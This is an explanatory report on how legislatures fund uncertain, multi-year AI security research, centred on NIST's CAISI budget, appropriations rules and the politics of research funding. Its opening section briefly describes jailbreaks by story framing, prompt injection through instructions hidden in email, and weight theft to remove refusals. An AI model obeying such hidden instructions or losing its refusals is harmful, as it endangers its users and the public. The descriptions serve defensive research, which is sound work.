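# Sustaining multi-year public funding for AI security research with uncertain outcomes

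## What AI security research is and how legislatures pay for research

AI security research means testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities and flaws, and protecting them from misuse, theft, attack and loss of control. The companies that build AI systems do much of this work. Governments also pay for some of it, because they have secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that companies lack, and because outsiders only partly trust a company's tests of its own product. In the United States, the government's work is based at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute.

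Some AI security research takes years, and nobody can promise when it will succeed or what it will deliver. But most legislatures approve money for only one year or a few years at a time. A research manager who wants to keep a team together has to work within the rules for that money, which differ between countries and even between accounts in the same budget.

### Three examples of the research

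To find out whether an AI model can carry out a cyberattack, testers build a closed copy of a computer network, plant weaknesses in it and give the model an attacker's tools. They record how far it gets, from finding a way in to stealing a password, moving to a second machine and reaching the data. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) includes this kind of testing among CAISI's planned tasks, along with tests for chemical and biological threats and the study of leading Chinese models. The product is a test report, which a manager can promise by a given date at a given price. Advances in the science of testing are harder to promise. For example, when a model fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have prompted it badly or stopped it too soon, and researchers have no general way to tell which.

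A second line of work tries to make models resist manipulation. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may do so when the user presents the request as part of a story. An AI agent that reads its owner's email may follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a message, an attack called prompt injection. Researchers collect the attacks that work, then train the model to refuse them or filter them out before they reach it. They can show that a model withstood a list of known attacks, but no known method guarantees that it will withstand attacks nobody has thought of yet. A five-year project on this problem could end with good evidence that its approach does not work.

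AI security research also covers theft of a model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the file can run the model and remove its refusals. Much of the protection is ordinary security engineering, such as giving fewer people access, encrypting the stored file and capping how fast data can leave the building. An agency can commission an audit or a written standard for these measures and expect to receive it. But stopping a foreign intelligence service that has recruited an employee is a research problem, as is keeping the weights secret while thousands of chips compute with them at full speed.

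So one team often does both sorts of work, and pays for them out of the same budget line.

### One dollar through the US system

The US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Agencies request research money long before the year begins. NIST sends its request to its parent, the Department of Commerce, which sends a combined request to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. When Gates and Szakal gave their briefing in June 2026, the request for fiscal 2028 was already at the department stage, more than fifteen months before that year began. The manager of an AI testing team therefore has to describe work on models that do not exist yet.

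The President's budget comes next. It is due by law on the first Monday in February, but the budget for fiscal 2027 came in early May, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 Appropriations*, a briefing by budget analysts. The budget is only a proposal, and for fiscal 2026 Congress gave the group of agencies that includes NIST about $15 billion more than the President had requested.

Separately, Congress may pass an authorisation, a law that sets up a programme and names a spending level for it without providing the money. House and Senate rules generally bar funding for purposes that no law authorises, and an authorisation removes that obstacle. The level it names is a poor predictor of actual funding. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group that favours more federal spending on AI, found that many science agencies were receiving less than the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022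 had authorised, including the Department of Energy's programme for advanced scientific computing (SCSP, 2024).

An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit public money. In each chamber of Congress, twelve subcommittees each draft one appropriations bill. The House passed the bill covering NIST for fiscal 2026 on 8 January 2026 and the Senate passed it on 15 January, three and a half months into the fiscal year it funds. The text, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST's research account $1,249,239,000. Of that, $405,331,366 goes to outside projects chosen by members of Congress, and NIST may not use it for anything else. The account therefore grew by 46% over the previous year, while the amount for NIST's own laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

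The bill's paragraph for NIST does not mention AI. The AI figures are in an explanatory statement that the appropriations committees published alongside the bill. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the statement sets a minimum for NIST's AI research and measurement work ("no less than" $55 million) but a maximum for expanding that work through CAISI ("up to" $10 million).

*The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) explains that committee statements of this sort create no legal duty unless the act itself incorporates them, though agencies tend to heed them as a sign of what Congress intends. The fiscal 2026 act incorporates the table of outside projects in NIST's account, but the NIST paragraph has no matching clause for AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version of the statement orders agencies to follow its directions and not to reallocate resources.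 Some of this has statutory backing, because the act requires an agency to give the committees 30 days' notice before it raises a programme's funding by more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less, or cuts it by 5%. For a $10 million programme, both thresholds are $500,000, roughly the cost of two or three senior researchers.

After the President signs, the agency has 45 days to send Congress a spending plan, which the executive branch reviews first. The Office of Management and Budget also releases the money in portions. The manager knows the real figure only after these steps. Money counts as committed, or "obligated" in budget language, when the agency signs a grant or contract or takes on a salary cost. The cash may leave the Treasury months or years later.

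These steps overlap from one year to the next. In the twelve-month calendar that Gates and Szakal presented, Congress settles fiscal 2026 funding and the executive branch reviews NIST's plan for spending it. Over the same twelve months, the President sends Congress the fiscal 2027 budget, the committees start amending their bills, and NIST and the Department of Commerce assemble the fiscal 2028 request. A manager drafting the 2028 request therefore does not know how much funding 2027 will bring and has few results from 2026 to cite. The amount for 2027 could still have varied widely. The administration requested $729.2 million for NIST's laboratories and the House committee proposed $725.4 million, both about 14% below the 2026 level, but the Senate committee had yet to act.

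### How long the money lasts

Congress decides how long an agency has to commit each appropriation. The default is one year unless the act states a longer period. Multi-year money has a later deadline, while no-year money, usually described as "to remain available until expended", has no deadline. The fiscal 2026 act contains all three. NIST's research account is no-year money. The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of university science outside medicine, has until 30 September 2027 to commit most of its research money, but only one year for the account that pays the staff who manage the grants. Aherne (2024), in *Appropriations Duration of Availability*, notes that salaries tend to get annual money, and construction and other long commitments get longer periods.

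| Kind of money | When the agency may commit it | What a manager can promise a new hire | What a manager can promise a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year | Until 30 September of that fiscal year | Pay until that date, then whatever Congress votes next | A grant, if both sides sign by 30 September |
| Multi-year | Until a later date that Congress sets, often a year on | Pay for a fixed term inside the window | Time for a proper competition, without a September rush |
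| No-year | Until the money runs out | A term as long as the balance will cover | A grant whose start date can slip |
| Advance appropriation | From the start of a later fiscal year | Next year's pay, unless Congress changes its mind | A second instalment with a law behind it |
| Continuing resolution | For the weeks or months of the stopgap | Continued pay for current staff; posts in a new programme wait | Continued work on existing awards; new awards often wait |

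The deadline applies to committing the money, not to doing the work. An agency that signs a three-year grant on 29 September can keep paying the university's bills after the money has expired for new commitments. One-year money can therefore support long projects if the agency funds every year of a grant from one year's budget. This is called up-front funding, and it means the agency can start fewer grants that year.

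Making an appropriation available for longer also does not make it larger. Aherne notes that accounts with multi-year money often still receive new money every year, and NIST's no-year account works this way. Suppose a team costs $2 million a year. A no-year appropriation of $2 million lets its manager spread one year's funding over eighteen months if hiring runs late. To guarantee the team's funding for five years, the manager would need $10 million in the account at the start.

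Congress could appropriate the full $10 million at once, but its accounting conventions discourage this. A multi-year or no-year appropriation counts in full against the budget of the first year the agency can use it, so money for the team's fourth and fifth years would compete with other programmes' immediate needs. A member can also object to longer availability on procedural grounds if no existing law authorises it.

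Advance appropriations avoid the accounting difficulty. Congress votes the money now, but it becomes available in a later budget year and counts against that year's budget. Congress first used advance appropriations in 1962, for airport construction grants. Because they commit future budgets, Congress has limited their total. The Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding* found that the few programmes with unusual funding timetables tend to be legal entitlements, serve vulnerable people or have very many beneficiaries. Veterans' hospitals and housing assistance are examples.

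Supporters of advance appropriations argue that they help programmes plan ahead and make long commitments. Sceptics reply that the benefit depends on how well anyone can forecast a programme's needs, and that Congress may prefer to review the funding every year. The forecasting objection has some force for AI security research, since nobody knows in 2026 which defences will look promising in 2028. It has less force against funding a core staff, because an agency can forecast that it will need people who know how to test models even when it can't yet say which models.

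### When the appropriation is late

Congress usually finishes its appropriations bills late and, in the meantime, passes stopgap laws called continuing resolutions, which keep agencies funded at roughly the previous year's level. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), Congress has needed at least one in all but three of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025, and the last year without one was 1997. On average, some part of the government has run on stopgaps for 118 days, nearly a third of the year, before Congress finished that year's bills.

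A stopgap usually provides last year's amount multiplied by the fraction of the year it covers. The continuing resolution that opened fiscal 2027 covers the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December 2026, so a programme that had $10 million in 2026 would get 72/365 of that, about $2 million. It could pay its staff but generally could not use the money for an activity that had no funding the year before. A standard clause also stops agencies from making grants that would pre-empt Congress's final decision on the year's funding. The administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, but under an ordinary stopgap that expansion has to wait.

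Congress can make exceptions to this, which budget staff call anomalies, but a small research centre has to compete for one. The White House's list of anomalies in late 2026 included more defence money, missile defence and wildfire suppression. An agency may also, in some circumstances, start new work with unexpired money from earlier years. NIST's no-year account is an advantage here, as long as the laboratory has kept some money in reserve.

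Sometimes Congress never replaces the stopgap with a regular spending bill. In fiscal 2025, most or all of the government ran on a continuing resolution for the full year. At other times the stopgap lapses, and agencies without usable money have to suspend all but essential work. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported two such lapses in 2026, the longer of which closed parts of the Department of Homeland Security for 76 days. NIST avoided both because its full-year bill had passed in January, but it has no such bill for fiscal 2027. In November, Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate's appropriations committee, expected another continuing resolution lasting into February or March.

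### Longer budgets in Britain and the European Union

Britain plans further ahead. The Treasury, its finance ministry, sets departments' budgets for several years at once in a spending review. The review of June 2025 fixed day-to-day budgets up to March 2029 and capital budgets up to March 2030. Research and development counts as capital, so its budgets are set for the longer period. Parliament still votes on the money each year, but a government with a majority can rely on the result, so research managers have little reason to fear a late vote. The House of Commons last refused such a request in 1919.

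Ministers set the plan, however, and can reopen it. The Treasury set most budgets for a single year in 2019, when Brexit was unsettled, and again in 2020, during the pandemic. It also limits how much unspent money departments may carry forward.

The European Union has the longest cycle of the three. Its multiannual financial framework, currently for 2021 to 2027, sets annual ceilings for each broad category of spending. The member governments must adopt the framework unanimously, with the European Parliament's consent. If they cannot agree on a new one in time, the ceilings from the final year of the old one stay in force. Horizon Europe, the Union's research programme, began the period with about €95.5 billion, and a university that wins one of its grants typically signs for the whole project, often three to five years. The ceilings do not protect a programme from cuts, however. When the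 governments revised the framework in 2024 to pay for aid to Ukraine and other new needs, they took €2.1 billion out of Horizon Europe.

### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

In Britain and the United States, a legislature generally cannot guarantee a laboratory ten years of money by passing a law that its successors cannot change. In Britain this follows from the sovereignty of Parliament. Each Parliament can make or repeal any law, so none can take that power from the next. American courts accept much the same principle for ordinary statutes. The democratic reason for the rule is that voters who elect a new legislature expect it to control taxes and spending, which it could not do if its predecessors had irrevocably committed the money. For the army, the US Constitution goes further and forbids any appropriation that lasts more than two years.

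The European framework is harder to undo because it rests on a treaty, which no single parliament can repeal. A US advance appropriation rests on an ordinary statute, and Congress can reduce it with another. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress approved $4 billion in advance for housing assistance at the start of fiscal 2012, then took back $650 million of it in the next appropriations act while adding new money for the same programme. In July 2025, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already appropriated for public broadcasting, which used to receive its money two years ahead.

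Contracts are the main exception. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court accepted that one legislature may repeal the general laws of another, but held that Georgia could not take back land it had already sold. The federal government has more freedom than a state to break a contract, though it may owe damages. A signed award is therefore safer for a university than money still in an agency's account, although US grant terms usually give the agency some way to end the award early.

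## Why uncertain returns are hard for a legislature to keep funding

Because no legislature can commit its successors, a ten-year research programme needs its funding approved again in every budget. Since about 1960, economists have had a good argument for why a country gains from publicly funding research with unpredictable results, but that argument gives an individual legislator much less reason to vote for such research ahead of something else.

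### The economic case for public money

Richard Nelson set out the argument in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow extended it in 1962. A company that pays for research bears the whole cost but collects only part of the benefit, because knowledge is cheap to copy. Suppose an AI company spends $5 million finding out why its agents obey instructions hidden in emails, and fixes the problem. Competitors can learn the method from a paper or from staff they hire away. People who never bought the company's product also gain, because criminals get into fewer accounts. The company weighs only its own share of these gains against the $5 million, so it may turn down a project that is well worth the money to the country.

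Uncertainty makes companies even more cautious. Arrow pointed out that a business can insure against fire but hardly against failed research, since an insured researcher would have less reason to try. A government with thousands of projects can take risks that would ruin a single firm. Research results are also hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge information before seeing it and has no need to pay for it afterwards. Nelson added that basic research often proves useful far from the field where it began, and few companies make a wide enough range of products to use the results.

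In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson judged that most of his original article still held, including its point that the uses of basic research are unpredictable. He corrected one claim, noting that companies can sometimes patent the results of basic research, which lets them keep more of the gain but causes problems for others who want to build on those results.

The argument gives no figure for how much a government should spend, and it takes for granted that the government will spend sensibly.

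### What a good bet looks like from outside

Suppose an agency funds twenty projects that all cost the same. Each has a 5% chance of success, and a success is worth 40 times the cost of one project. On average one of the twenty succeeds, returning twice what the agency spent on all of them. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

On average, the agency can expect to double its money, a return few public programmes can match. But it should also expect about nineteen of its twenty projects to fail visibly, and there is a 36% chance that all twenty will. A legislator looking only at the results could not tell a good but unlucky programme from a bad one. The agency would need to fund 59 projects to bring the chance that they all fail below 5%.

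The 64% chance of at least one success is correct only if the projects succeed or fail independently. AI security projects often share an assumption, such as that future models will work much like present ones. Suppose this assumption has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 10% chance of success, and if it is false, all of them fail. Each project still has a 5% chance overall and the expected return is still double the outlay, but the chance of at least one success drops to 44%. The expected return also depends on each success adding value. If later successes merely duplicate the first, the expected return falls to about 1.3 times the outlay, even when the projects are independent.

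### Elections and local jobs

A five-year project that starts in 2027 will produce results in 2032, after two congressional elections and a presidential one. Politicians who approve it now may be out of office by then, which probably makes them reluctant to fund it.

The evidence that politicians avoid long-term investments is mixed. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviewed 57 studies of when governments accept costs now for benefits later. Some found that democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years. Others found that members of the US House were more likely to support environmental bills shortly before an election, and that Canadian local politicians were just as willing to invest in infrastructure when an election was near. Politicians who feel safe in their seats seem more willing to invest, though there are exceptions. Scholars also disagree about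 voters. Some blame impatience, while others think voters doubt that a distant benefit will ever arrive. Managers of AI security research would find that doubt harder to address than impatience, because they are also unsure whether their work will produce benefits.

Some research has a more immediate appeal to legislators because it brings jobs and money to their districts. Law, Miller and Tonon (2005) traced how Congress has reserved a significant part of the Department of Agriculture's research money for particular projects since 1965. The department had sought the original legislation for its own purposes, not to help members reward their districts. Farmers and often a state university will support a study of a wheat disease, but testing whether an AI model can help someone make a nerve agent protects everybody slightly and no district in particular. In NIST's fiscal 2026 budget, Congress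 likewise funded projects its members had chosen while trimming money for the laboratories.

### When prevention works, nothing happens

Successful security research also produces no result that voters can see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) measured how US voters respond to government spending on disaster prevention. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and disaster damage estimates for almost all of the 3,141 US counties. They separated relief spending, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness spending, such as flood control and hurricane planning. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

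Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, because counties differ in politics, wealth and exposure to storms. They also adjusted for whatever affected all counties in the same election, such as the national economy. They estimated whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more in the previous three years, allowing for the damage and the party's earlier vote.

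Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per resident was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and the overall estimate is roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

This matters because preparedness spending appears to reduce damage. A 1% increase in spending over two presidential terms was associated with about 0.1% less damage in the next term. Because damage was much larger than preparedness spending, that came to $7.37 saved per dollar spent within one four-year election cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimate the total saving at about $15 per dollar, assuming 4% interest and protections that lose 6% of their value a year. These figures are averages for the projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on its list would probably save less.

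They also examined why voters were indifferent to preparedness spending. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes either, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main cause. Large projects earned no more votes than small ones. Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness payments of that kind.

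A disaster or scare can raise interest in prevention for a time. US spending on biodefence rose sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved a measure with $4.1 billion for flood control. That year, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities, but by mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top rebuilding concern.

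Congress writes the appropriations, but Healy and Malhotra studied presidential votes, and their estimates for Senate elections were too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Still, if voters give no credit for flood walls, which are a proven technology, they seem unlikely to give credit for research that may not work.

Legislators can easily hear about failed projects. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that supporters of government technology programmes may be reluctant to allow many failures because opponents will present them as proof that the whole programme has failed. Managers then have a reason to pick safe projects, including ones that companies might have paid for themselves.

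### Competing for money every year

Research agencies also compete with everything else Congress funds annually. In fiscal 1994, when Congress had capped its total annual spending, President Clinton asked for enough research money to keep pace with inflation. Congress cut his request by $4.4 billion, mostly to give other domestic programmes more than he had asked for, and federal research spending fell by more than 5% after inflation (Cohen and Noll, *Privatizing Public Research*, 1995).

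Cohen and Noll thought research had become an easier target for budget cuts because the Cold War was over. Defence had been the main reason for federal research spending since the Second World War, and they doubted that the new reason, helping American industry to compete, would attract such lasting support. They expected some projects to fail and the successful ones to make enemies of the firms that lost business to them. One of their examples was NIST's Advanced Technology Program, which shared the cost of companies' research. Its budget grew from $10 million in 1990 to $200 million in 1994, and Clinton wanted $750 million a year by 1997. But the budget fell after Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, and Congress abolished the program in 2007.

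Research is also vulnerable when governments cut spending overall. In the studies Ogami reviewed, during austerity in rich democracies, research and infrastructure lost part of their share of spending, while education and childcare held up better. One explanation is that the public sees the benefits of education and childcare sooner.

Even a small annual risk accumulates. A programme with a 90% chance of renewal each year has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting through ten renewals.

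| Chance of renewal each year | Chance of lasting five years | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% |

Suppose the twenty projects described earlier need all ten years to produce anything. With a 90% chance of renewal each year, the chance that the programme survives and has at least one success is only 22%. Doubling the budget to fund forty projects would raise this to 30%, but keeping twenty projects and raising the annual chance of renewal to 98% would raise it further, to 52%.

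These figures assume that each year's decision is independent of the others, which is unrealistic. A programme that has survived five years usually has experienced staff, allies on the committees and a place in last year's budget, so its sixth renewal may be safer than its first. Renewal chances also differ between programmes. If half have a 98% chance of renewal each year and half have 82%, the average is still 90%, but 48% of all the programmes last ten years. A change of government, however, can threaten many programmes at once. Many budget decisions also fall between full renewal and cancellation, and a programme that loses a fifth of its money may officially continue after its best researchers have left.

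### Starting too big and running too long

Managers can protect a programme by making it large. The economist Linda Cohen explained this incentive in a 1991 interview with the journalist Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*. She said that people do not expect to last if they stick to small science projects, so they look for safety in size and let a project grow into "a monster in its own right".

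*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) presents case histories of six federal programmes: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. "Pork barrel" is American slang for public spending that a politician secures mainly to please local voters. Before a programme starts, few jobs depend on it, and legislators can argue about its merits. A small research project offers their districts little, so they are tempted to fund a large demonstration plant before the research justifies one. Once construction begins, the plant supports workers and suppliers whether or not the technology is any good, and their representatives defend it through delays and rising costs.

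The Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee was the clearest case. A breeder reactor makes new nuclear fuel while it generates electricity. The idea looked sensible in the 1960s, when planners expected fast-growing demand for electricity, scarce uranium and a booming nuclear industry. By 1975, Cohen told Michaud, none of those expectations held, but work on the plant continued for another eight years. As its cost rose, the government cut the smaller-scale research that might have produced a better design. According to ITIF (2017), a Washington think tank that studies innovation policy, the project took 14 years and more than $5 billion, and the reactor was never finished.

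Cohen thought it reasonable to pay to find out whether something works, and she did not count a programme as a failure just because its product never sold. She objected to continuing a programme unchanged once the answer was known, which she found in four of the six cases. Only the satellites had clearly paid off, though she also considered solar cells a technical success.

Later researchers have softened this verdict. Some technologies in the synthetic fuels programme came into commercial use within two decades of the book's publication. *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support* (Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus, 2018) describes the resulting dilemma for governments: companies have weak incentives to build large demonstration projects, and governments have a poor record of running them.

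*Across the “Second Valley of Death”* (Hart 2017), a study for ITIF, tested the pork-barrel thesis on 53 energy projects that began under President Obama. By June 2017, 28 were complete and 14 had ended early, including many of the largest. The worst case was FutureGen, a plan to capture carbon from a coal plant in Illinois. The Bush administration dropped it in 2008, and the Obama administration revived it with strong support from the state's politicians. But the 2009 stimulus act, which paid for most of the 53 projects, required agencies to spend all the money by 30 September 2015. FutureGen could not meet the deadline, and the Department of Energy ended it after spending roughly $125 million of a budget that had grown to $1.65 billion.

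The stimulus money needed no annual vote, so projects had some security while they ran. Their supporters would have had to ask Congress for more money to keep them going past the deadline. Hart warned that the conditions that helped the department stop bad projects, including a House majority keen to cut spending, might not last.

Small grants carry less of this risk. According to an essay in The American Prospect, the National Institutes of Health and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency award large sums with little such interference. It argues that small projects offer members of Congress too little to fight over, while very large ones attract enough attention for party and ideology to outweigh local interests. CAISI's AI security work is a small project by this standard, since most of it consists of tests and staff time. It is unlikely to become another Clinch River, but it has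 few suppliers who would complain if it closed.

### When governments do invest for the long term

*Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs, 2011) uses the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to study when legislatures accept large costs now for benefits decades away. According to Boston's summary of the findings in *Governing for the Future* (2014), they are most likely to do so when politicians feel fairly safe from defeat, leaders broadly agree that the policy will deliver and is unlikely to fail, and well-organised groups find the investment acceptable given their other options.

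The last condition explains a puzzle in an earlier paper, *The Politics of When* by Jacobs (2008). In 1977 Congress passed what was then the largest peacetime tax increase in US history to shore up public pensions, and in 1983 it imposed further tax rises and benefit cuts. Britain's government had a large majority in 1986 and could have done something similar, but it mostly chose cuts that would fall on future pensioners. According to Jacobs, organised groups prefer to shift the cost of solving a long-term problem onto others, but accept it themselves when political institutions prevent this. Power in Washington was widely shared, which made the cost harder to shift.

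Even these investments relied on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. The 1983 law was supposed to keep the US system solvent until about 2060, but the system's trustees now expect its reserves to run out in the early 2030s.

AI security research easily meets the electoral safety condition, because no member of Congress is likely to lose a seat over $10 million. Agreement about results is much harder to reach. Pension planners know roughly how many people will retire in thirty years because those people are already alive, but AI researchers have nothing comparable to work from. The companies with most to gain from better security also have less reason to press for the research, because they can leave some of the cost of an attack to their customers and the public.

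### The case for voting every year

A legislature that paid for a project ten years in advance would have already funded the years after it learned the project was failing. Annual votes let it move money from a failing project to a better one, which matters in a field where a new generation of models can make last year's plan obsolete. They also require officials to explain regularly how they have spent public money. Congress used its annual votes to end the Clinch River reactor project in 1983 and to cancel the Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993, after construction had begun.

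But Congress had funded Clinch River year after year before that. An annual vote lets legislators stop a bad programme, though they may have local reasons to keep it going. A fixed deadline seems to have worked better for the energy projects that Hart studied.

Supporters of annual review can also point out that US science budgets have often been fairly stable. Even the 1994 cut that worried Cohen and Noll was only a little over 5% after inflation. Their forecast of a lasting decline was too pessimistic, and within a decade Congress had doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health.

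Fiscal 2026 was a much harder test. The administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by 57%, from $9.06 billion to $3.9 billion, NASA's science budget by 47%, from $7.3 billion to $3.9 billion, and the Department of Energy's Office of Science by 14%, from $8.2 billion to $7.1 billion. The act that Congress passed in January 2026 gave the NSF $8.75 billion, NASA science $7.25 billion and the Office of Science $8.4 billion. It reduced their combined funding by about $0.2 billion, compared with the roughly $9.7 billion the administration had proposed.

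In this case, the annual vote protected research because Congress had to agree to the new budget levels. These three budgets also support universities and laboratories across the country, so many members' constituencies stood to lose funding. A new programme has no such network of recipients, and the same act did not guarantee any money for CAISI's expansion.

Researchers still faced uncertainty, because Congress did not settle the matter until January 2026, more than half a year after the administration published its proposals in the spring of 2025. During that time, a university deciding how many doctoral students to admit had to allow for the possibility that the National Science Foundation would lose over half its budget.

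## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. No law defined its job or protected its existence, so the Trump administration could change its purpose without asking Congress. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and refocused it on national security risks and foreign AI. A month later the White House's AI Action Plan added tasks such as evaluating Chinese models, writing standards and bringing AI specialists into government. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger centre, points out that the plan recommends these tasks but does not legally require them.

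### Three years at $10 million

CAISI's appropriation stayed the same while its mandate changed. CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, its report on a July 2026 House hearing. Flat funding was a fair result in 2026, because the administration had proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million that year and Congress refused, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill.

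The centre also received a $10 million loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their technology. The loan was for building evaluation tools and testing models and their safeguards. The Institute for Progress counts half of it in 2026, which brings CAISI's funding for that year to about $15 million.

A loan suits a one-off purchase better than a team's salaries. At the end of fiscal 2026, CAISI faced a funding cliff, a sharp fall in funding when a time-limited source runs out. Its resources would drop by a third, from $15 million to $10 million a year, unless it had saved some of the loan or NIST found money elsewhere. Repayment may also have worried the centre's supporters. According to a House Science Committee record, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed an amendment in June 2026 covering appropriations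 and the reimbursement of loans, then withdrew it.

### The request for $27 million

The administration asked Congress to more than make up the loss. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for CAISI, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. (The $28 million in Gates and Szakal's briefing probably includes an inflation adjustment for NIST's other AI work.) About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. No other NIST programme would get an increase beyond inflation. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for the July hearing, put the cut to NIST as a whole at 54%, much of it from dropping projects that members of Congress had chosen.

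The increase would create 34 posts, including some for AI scientists and specialists in offensive hacking. NIST assumed that each post would be vacant for an average of three months in the first year, so pay and benefits make up only $5.1 million of the $16 million. Most of the rest would go to contracts, equipment, services and running costs. Employing all 34 people for a full year would cost about $1.7 million more. Congress would have to provide that money in fiscal 2028 to keep these staff, or CAISI would have to cut something else.

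NIST proposes to measure the results by counting published test reports on advanced models. With the increase, CAISI would publish eight in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four and five without it. But a count of reports doesn't measure advances in the science of testing, and it might discourage that research by favoring staff time spent on reports.

### Waiting for the 2027 appropriation

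The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal year 2027 bill on a party-line vote on 13 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). The committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, lists AI among the technologies it supports but gives no amount for CAISI. The bill gives NIST's laboratories slightly less in total than the administration wanted. The administration's plan made room for CAISI by cutting other laboratory work, including $53 million from measurement science and $30 million from quantum research. Unless Congress accepts similar cuts, the bill leaves little room for CAISI to grow.

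The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. In the summary that opens its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee supports AI research at NIST and other agencies in general terms but does not give an amount for the centre.

In the meantime, CAISI is running on a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December 2026 and would not normally cover the new posts. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the campaign group Stand Up for Science Foundation, describes funding levels as unsettled. If another stopgap lasts until March, as Senator Rounds thought possible, NIST will have about half a year left to hire 34 people. It could carry unspent no-year money into 2028, but a large balance can make the next increase look unnecessary.

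### A bill with no agreed price

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI the legal basis it lacks. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, was also working on a much wider draft with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the draft would write existing AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. It would also have authorised $100 million for CAISI, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Most Democrats objected to the provision on state laws, so the two sponsors turned to trying to pass parts of the draft separately.

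H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 and change the centre's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that at the meeting Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that it was not possible "right now to know exactly how much money is required", but expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for a House vote. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, because he did not know how many it needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favoured more money but did not want the sum to endanger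 the bill.

Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that a House rule also kept the bill from exceeding $20 million, a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. They said the rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but the committee's record lists Obernolte's as withdrawn. The rule and the uncertainty probably reinforced each other, because a sponsor who wants an exception to a spending ceiling needs a good reason for a particular number, and Obernolte did not have one.

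To price a testing programme, a budget officer has to guess how many important models will come out each year, how many dangers to test each one for, and what each test will cost. With ten models, four kinds of danger and $500,000 per test, the programme would cost $20 million a year; with fifteen models, six kinds of danger and $1 million per test, it would cost $90 million. Nobody in 2026 could rule out either set of assumptions for 2029. Research on new defences is even harder to price. A legislator who doubts the assumptions can use last year's amount or an existing ceiling instead, since neither requires a forecast.

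The committee accepted amendments that added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking of AI systems that carry out AI research, but it left the $20 million unchanged.

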